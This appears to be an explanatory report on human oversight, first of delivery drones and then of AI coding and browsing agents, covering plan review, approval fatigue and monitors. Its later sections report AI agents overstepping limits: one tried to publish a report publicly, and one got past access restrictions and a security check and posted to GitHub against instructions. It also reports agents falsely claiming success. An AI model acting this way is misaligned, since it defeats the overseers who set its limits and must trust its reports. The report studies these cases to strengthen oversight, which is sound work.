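| False alarms | 10% | 30% |
| d′ | 1.282 + 1.282 = 2.56 | 1.751 + 0.524 = 2.28 |
| c | 0 | −0.61 |

Operators catch more faults with display B but are worse at distinguishing them from justified departures. If operators with display A lowered their threshold until they also had 30 per cent false alarms, they would catch about 98 per cent of the faults.

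Suppose the drones in service make 1,000 unexpected manoeuvres, of which 20 are faults. With display A, operators catch 18 faults and intervene needlessly 98 times. With display B, they catch about 19 and intervene needlessly 294 times. Display B therefore adds about 160 needless interventions for each extra fault caught. If a crash is 50 times as bad as a late parcel, as in the earlier example, display A is the better choice. If a crash is 500 times as bad, display B as tested is better than display A as tested, but the best option may be display A with a briefing that tells operators to intervene sooner. The assessor would have to test that too, since operators may change their habits less than intended.

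With 50 faults and 50 justified departures for each display, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.28 in d′, and it would take about 600 of each to be reasonably sure of the gap. The shift in readiness is larger and would probably show up with 50. The calculation also fails if operators catch every fault, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faults, so 30 out of 30 becomes 30.5 out of 31. The same correction applies to the false alarms.

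### Choosing the number of trials

A perfect score in a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true chance of missing a fault is p, the chance of catching n faults in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, an assessor sets this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 30 trials, p is 9.5 per cent. An operator who misses almost one fault in ten could therefore pass a test of 30 faults without a miss. Requiring more trials lowers the limit:

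| To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below | Trials if there are no misses | Trials if there is one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The assessor has to choose how many trials to run and how many misses to allow before testing starts. If a company can keep adding trials after each miss until the result looks good, the 95 per cent no longer holds.

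A strict test will also reject many good arrangements. If operators miss 0.5 per cent of faults on average, half the permitted 1 per cent, they have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. A company that wants a fair chance of passing should plan a larger test that allows a few misses.

The table assumes each trial is independent, but repeated trials on the same person are not. Suppose 5 per cent of a company's operators wrongly believe the drone avoids cranes by itself, and these operators miss every crane. A test with ten operators has a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. The ten could then catch 30 cranes each, giving 300 trials without a miss, even though the miss rate across the company is 5 per cent.

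Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the formula

effective trials = total trials / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of trials per operator, and ρ is the correlation between one operator's results. If ρ is 0.2, ten operators with 30 trials each provide only about as much information as 44 independent trials. Sixty operators with five trials each provide the equivalent of 167. The assessor can't estimate ρ from a test without misses and has to take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value. Where there is a choice, more operators are better than more trials per operator.

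*Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) studied certified drone pilots during regularly scheduled flights between medical sites in New York State. The researchers had to treat repeated measurements of the same pilots as dependent, and the small sample gave them little statistical power. They found few differences in the pilots' performance or situation awareness as autonomy increased, and they suggest the reason may have been that the pilots were few and similar to one another. Barnhart's failure to find a difference between levels of planning automation may also reflect limited power. An assessor should not accept "no significant difference" as proof that a cheaper display is as safe unless the test was large enough to detect a difference that would matter.

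### Why laboratory results flatter

Even a large test can overstate how well operators will do on the job. Kaber's trials were short, and Bogg and Birrell's participants encountered problems often, whereas a delivery operator might go weeks without seeing a real fault.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool, much as an airport screener searches luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

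Signal detection theory offers an explanation. When faults are rare, most unexpected manoeuvres are harmless, so an operator who wants to make the fewest errors should demand more evidence before acting. Suppose an operator with display A catches 90 per cent of faults when half of the unexpected manoeuvres are faults. If only 1 in 100 is a fault, the same operator would catch just 30 per cent of faults at the threshold that minimises total errors, with no change in d′.

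But if the operator treats a missed fault as 50 times as bad as a needless intervention, the best threshold gives a hit rate of about 84 per cent. Operators therefore need to know the plan and how much worse one error is than the other. A test that deducts one point for either error would teach them the wrong threshold.

Time on watch is a separate problem. Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on effective monitoring from vigilance experiments such as Norman Mackworth's, in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report occasional jumps that were twice as long as usual. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* cites research in which drone operators' situation awareness declined with mental fatigue on long missions with few breaks. It also cites work that links long surveillance flights to worse performance and loss of engagement. These findings make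 a decline likely, but an assessor can't use them to predict how large it will be with a particular display.

Participants also know that they are in a test, and after the first fault they expect another. Victor and colleagues reduced this problem in their test-track experiments by giving each driver only one critical event, after a long period of nearly perfect automation. An assessor can copy that design by having operators work a full shift in the simulator with at most one fault, at an unannounced time.

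At one fault per four-hour watch, 299 trials would take 1,196 hours and 59 trials would take 236. A practical compromise is to use short sessions with many faults to choose between displays, then test the chosen display on long watches. If operators catch 98 per cent of faults in the short sessions but only 80 per cent on the long watches, the assessor should use the 80 per cent when deciding whether the arrangement is safe.

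### What the standards require

Aviation regulators require some of this testing, but the published requirements leave the pass mark largely to the assessor. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) adopted a method for assessing the risk of drone operations, UK SORA, in March 2025, according to the CAA's *Decision No. 46* (2025). It grades operations by the level of assurance they need, called a SAIL, which runs from 1 to 6. The CAA's *OSO 20* sets out the human factors evaluation for each level:

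| SAIL | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Evaluate the interface by inspection or analysis |
| 4 and 5 | Evaluate it by demonstrations or simulations, and justify the validity of any simulated environment |
| 6 | Also assess workload in normal and emergency situations, the effectiveness and delays of emergency procedures, and the priority of alarms |

At SAIL 6, the CAA may also ask to witness the evaluation. But *OSO 20* doesn't specify a detection rate, a number of trials or a test of whether operators know the plan. Applicants at the lower levels can also offer flying hours as evidence, such as 3,000 hours for a SAIL 3 operation. These hours help show that the procedures work, but if few faults occur in them, they are weak evidence of whether operators would catch one.

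The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to testing behaviour. Its *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes how companies can validate contingency and emergency procedures through flight tests or simulations. For operations that need high assurance, the flight tests should cover the whole range of conditions in which the drone may fly, or be demonstrably conservative. The company and the authority agree on the number of flight tests. EASA also suggests using a workload rating scale to judge whether procedures are too complex. A company could use the same flights to introduce departures from the plan and record how operators respond. The departures would need to be unannounced, because a crew that knows it is about to practise a lost link provides no evidence about whether it would notice one.

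In the United States, the FAA's rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, Part 108, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The proposed version would not require the people supervising these flights to hold a pilot's certificate. The FAA reasons that the industry increasingly relies on technology instead of human intervention for safety (quoted in DroneXL, 2025, *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained*). A company that takes this view should have a safety case that doesn't depend on operators catching faults. Otherwise, it needs evidence that its operators can catch them, whether or not they need a certificate.

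BSI's *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (BSI Flex 1887, 2025) covers how to select and train remote operators of road vehicles and how to assess and maintain their competence. This guidance is not legally binding and currently applies only to development testing and advanced trials, but a company moving to a permanent service can still use it as a starting point.

*MGN 703*, the UK guidance for remotely operated ships, deals more directly with long watches. It includes rest breaks, overlapping watches for a full handover, and regular assessment of each operator's performance. These assessments would be a good time to repeat the freeze questions and a few unannounced departures, because after months without a fault, an operator who passed before the service opened may have lost the habit of checking.

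## Reviewing and following the plans of AI software agents

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files, running commands or clicking through web pages, and carries them out with tools. A developer who asks an agent to fix an error and leaves for ten minutes may return to twenty changed files. That developer is an operator too, and needs to know what the agent will do next and what it will do if something fails.

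*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes several ways to supervise such an agent. A plan preview shows the intended work before the agent does anything consequential. Step confirmation makes the agent stop for approval when its next action is irreversible, ambiguous or unusual. The operator can also interrupt the agent or take over while it works. Until recently, agents typically ran from start to finish and users inspected only the final result, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025).

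### One task, from plan to unplanned action

Suppose an operator asks a coding agent to report on last week's server errors and share the report with the team. The agent proposes a plan:

1. Read last week's logs in the project folder.
2. Count the errors by type and write a report.
3. Check the totals against the logs.
4. Upload the report to the team's internal drive.

The operator approves it, and the agent starts work.

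| Agent's action | In the plan? | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Opens six log files | Yes | None |
| Unpacks a copy of a seventh, which is compressed | No, but step 1 needs it | None |
| Writes the report and checks the totals | Yes | Check a few totals |
| Tries to upload the report, and fails | Yes | Find out what it will do next |
| Tries to publish the report on a public website | No | Stop it |

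Most of this example is invented, but the last two actions are real. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company involving its coding agent, Claude Code. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

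The approved plan left out what the agent should do if the upload failed, just as a drone's route may leave out what happens if the link fails. Step 4 should have ended with "If the upload fails, keep the report in the project folder and stop." *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that written plans in open-source projects most often contained implementation steps, file locations, and tests, which it treats as the minimum for a usable plan. The error-report plan has all three but still omits the failed upload, so a reviewer also has to ask what the agent will do when a step fails.

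An operator who approved every action would have seen the public upload as one more prompt after a series of harmless ones. If the operator had checked only at the end, the report would already have been public.

### What people catch when they review a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit-card bill. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could approve, correct or replace each action as it came up, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed.

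Among participants who could not edit the plans, only 3 to 21 per cent distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and group, while 81 to 97 per cent trusted a correct one. They seem to have trusted nearly any plan that was tidy and covered the request. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate.

Users' edits fixed some plans and damaged others. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, and only 10 to 13 per cent did with editing, even though a tutorial had explained this limit. Editing tended to make correct plans worse, reducing the success rate in an alarm-setting task from about 92 to 78 per cent.

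Checking each action helped when the agent's plan was correct but it carried the plan out wrongly. In a task about a trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. It succeeded 3 to 6 per cent of the time by itself and 22 or 23 per cent of the time when participants could correct its actions, though most participants still did not notice the mismatch.

Trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake, however. He and colleagues counted trust as justified only when experts had given the plan full marks. But without human involvement, the flawed credit-card plan led to the right result 78 per cent of the time, and the perfect plan for Japan 6 per cent of the time. Overall, about a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan still went wrong. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those of 2026, so its error rates are out of date, though people's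 readiness to trust a tidy plan may have changed less.

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied a newer agent at Microsoft. Twenty-four spreadsheet users completed one task with a planning mode and one without. In planning mode, the agent could read the workbook but not change it. It asked clarifying questions and then proposed up to seven one-sentence steps.

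Only ten participants changed the first plan, and two edited it directly. But they answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and 44 per cent of the requirements they expressed came from those answers, compared with about 8 per cent from reading the plan. Operators can accept a finished plan at a glance, but they have to supply information to answer a question. Participants needed fewer rounds of correction afterwards (1.4 compared with 2.2), although they took longer overall and their spreadsheets were about as good either way.

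In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), also from Microsoft, the user and the agent agree on a plan before work starts. A progress bar then shows which step the agent has reached, and any new plan needs the user's approval. Twelve people used it to simultaneously order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices. They often edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences.

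One of them noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial site, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. Better plan awareness would not have helped, because this person already knew what the agent should have been doing and saw that it was doing something else. A wrong ticket price was also unlikely to do much harm.

Mozannar and colleagues then replaced the human user with a language model that had a human-written plan for each task. The agent's success rate rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent, although it asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. Some of this gain did not come from planning, because the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks. Good feedback on a plan can still be valuable, but the experiment does not show that ordinary users would give it.

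### Approving each action

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission to take an action. They may read plans more carefully, but the difference could also arise because most permission requests are for safe, routine commands, and because someone who rejects a plan may just have thought of a better idea.

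Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, during which one request was to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This is the rare-target problem again, and here the designer caused it by having the agent ask about so many harmless actions.

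An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. The comparison also covers commands that were dangerous in themselves, so it doesn't show that the check would notice a harmless-looking action that the operator had not asked for.

Designers can make an agent ask for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Magentic-UI always asks before an action that its developers have marked as irreversible, and uses a language model to judge doubtful cases. Even so, six of the 12 users thought it unnecessary to approve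 adding an item to a shopping cart.

### Letting the agent run, and interrupting it

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.

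Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users approve less and watch more. This is plausible, but these users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. The figures also do not show that people interrupt when it matters. In 32 per cent of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, and Anthropic could not check the sorting by hand because of privacy rules.

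By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests. In August, Anthropic began making its automated check the default on several subscriptions, in place of manual approval. Operators who no longer approve each action depend more on knowing the plan, because they have to recognise for themselves when to step in.

Users also have to be watching the agent. The median turn in early 2026 lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that most oversight tools assume the user has time for a deliberate inspection, which a short wait does not allow. Few people will spend a long run watching, even though they would have time to inspect the work. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because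 there was too much of it. One said that following it closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user.

Many errors give no sign that would prompt an operator to interrupt. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or faulty code that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden faults while feeling highly confident, in some cases because they ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the fault.

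### An agent that acted outside its instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI tested it internally on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark where the task is to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's own instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

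The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour getting past restrictions on outside access, then posted the result on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but participants in the speedrun had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

A supervisor who had read only the benchmark's instructions would have thought the submission was a normal last step. Someone who knew about the Slack instruction could have recognised that the submission departed from it, and might have wondered much earlier why a model with finished results was still working. An hour is much more time to intervene than a falling helicopter allows, but it helps only if someone is following the whole session.

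In another case, the model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was working around a security check. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking individual actions was not enough, because each action could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome no one would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs.

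When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of those, the model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran, so the low severity was partly luck. The post does not report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and an assessor would need both before relying on such a monitor.

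### Where the comparison with aircraft holds and where it fails

Much of the advice for drone operators also applies to people supervising AI agents. Operators need to know the contingencies beforehand, too many requests make them less attentive, and it is usually sensible to pause the system before diagnosing a problem. An agent's own report is weak evidence that it succeeded. *CURA* (2026) describes tests in which 90 per cent of failed runs ended with a claim of success.

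Deviation from a plan is much harder to measure for a software agent than for a drone. A drone has a planned position at every moment, so a conformance monitor can calculate how far it is from that position. But two software agents can correctly fix the same error without running any of the same commands. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores agents on how many of their planned steps they complete. Extra actions don't lower the score unless they replace or prevent a planned step, so an agent that did everything in the error-report plan and then published the report could get full marks. This is a fair way to measure whether agents finish what they planned, but it would be a poor way to alert operators to unplanned actions.

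The plan also keeps changing for good reasons. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) can replan when, for example, a failed test reveals a deeper problem. On one set of web-browsing puzzles, Magentic-UI replanned in 52.9 per cent of tasks. Operators who have to approve every revision may soon do so without reading, but if they approve none, the plan they remember goes out of date. A reasonable compromise is to ask for approval only when a revision changes the result, the places the agent may write to, or anything that can't be undone.

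The speed of agents makes this compromise more important. An agent can send an email before anyone has read the line announcing it, and a sent email can't be stopped, so the operator has to approve it beforehand. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 250 actions would need to ask about two of them. Real tasks will vary widely around this average, and the agent or its software has to recognise which actions are irreversible.

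The largest difference is that an autopilot steers by its waypoints, while a written plan may not determine what a software agent does. A language model reads the plan as text, along with its other input, and may give more weight to something else, as OpenAI's model did with the benchmark's instructions. *From Plan to Action* (2026) tested coding agents under eight plan settings, including no plan, a reordered plan and periodic reminders of the plan, and found that they did not reliably follow the plans they were given. The reminders reduced violations, but agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

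Kumar and colleagues ran into the same problem while building their planning mode. An agent with instructions for both planning and execution sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning. They solved this by giving the planning to a separate agent with no editing tools.

Limits are therefore more dependable than steps, as long as software enforces them. Before starting an agent, a developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) writes a "change contract" that lists "allowed files, expected behavior, and what it must not touch". This resembles a drone's corridor, where the exact path may vary within set bounds. For the error report, the limits could be "Read the project folder, write one new file there, upload only to the internal drive." A monitor could check every action against these limits. Unpacking a log into temporary storage would need an exception,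 and the attempt to publish the report would trigger an alert no matter how the agent had revised its plan.

An agent can stay within its limits and still get the work wrong, for instance by leaving the compressed log out of the count without telling anyone. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether automated monitors can find consequential choices like this and point to the evidence, so that the user can check them. The operator of the error-report agent could do part of this by hand, asking the agent for a list of the files it had counted and comparing that list with the folder.
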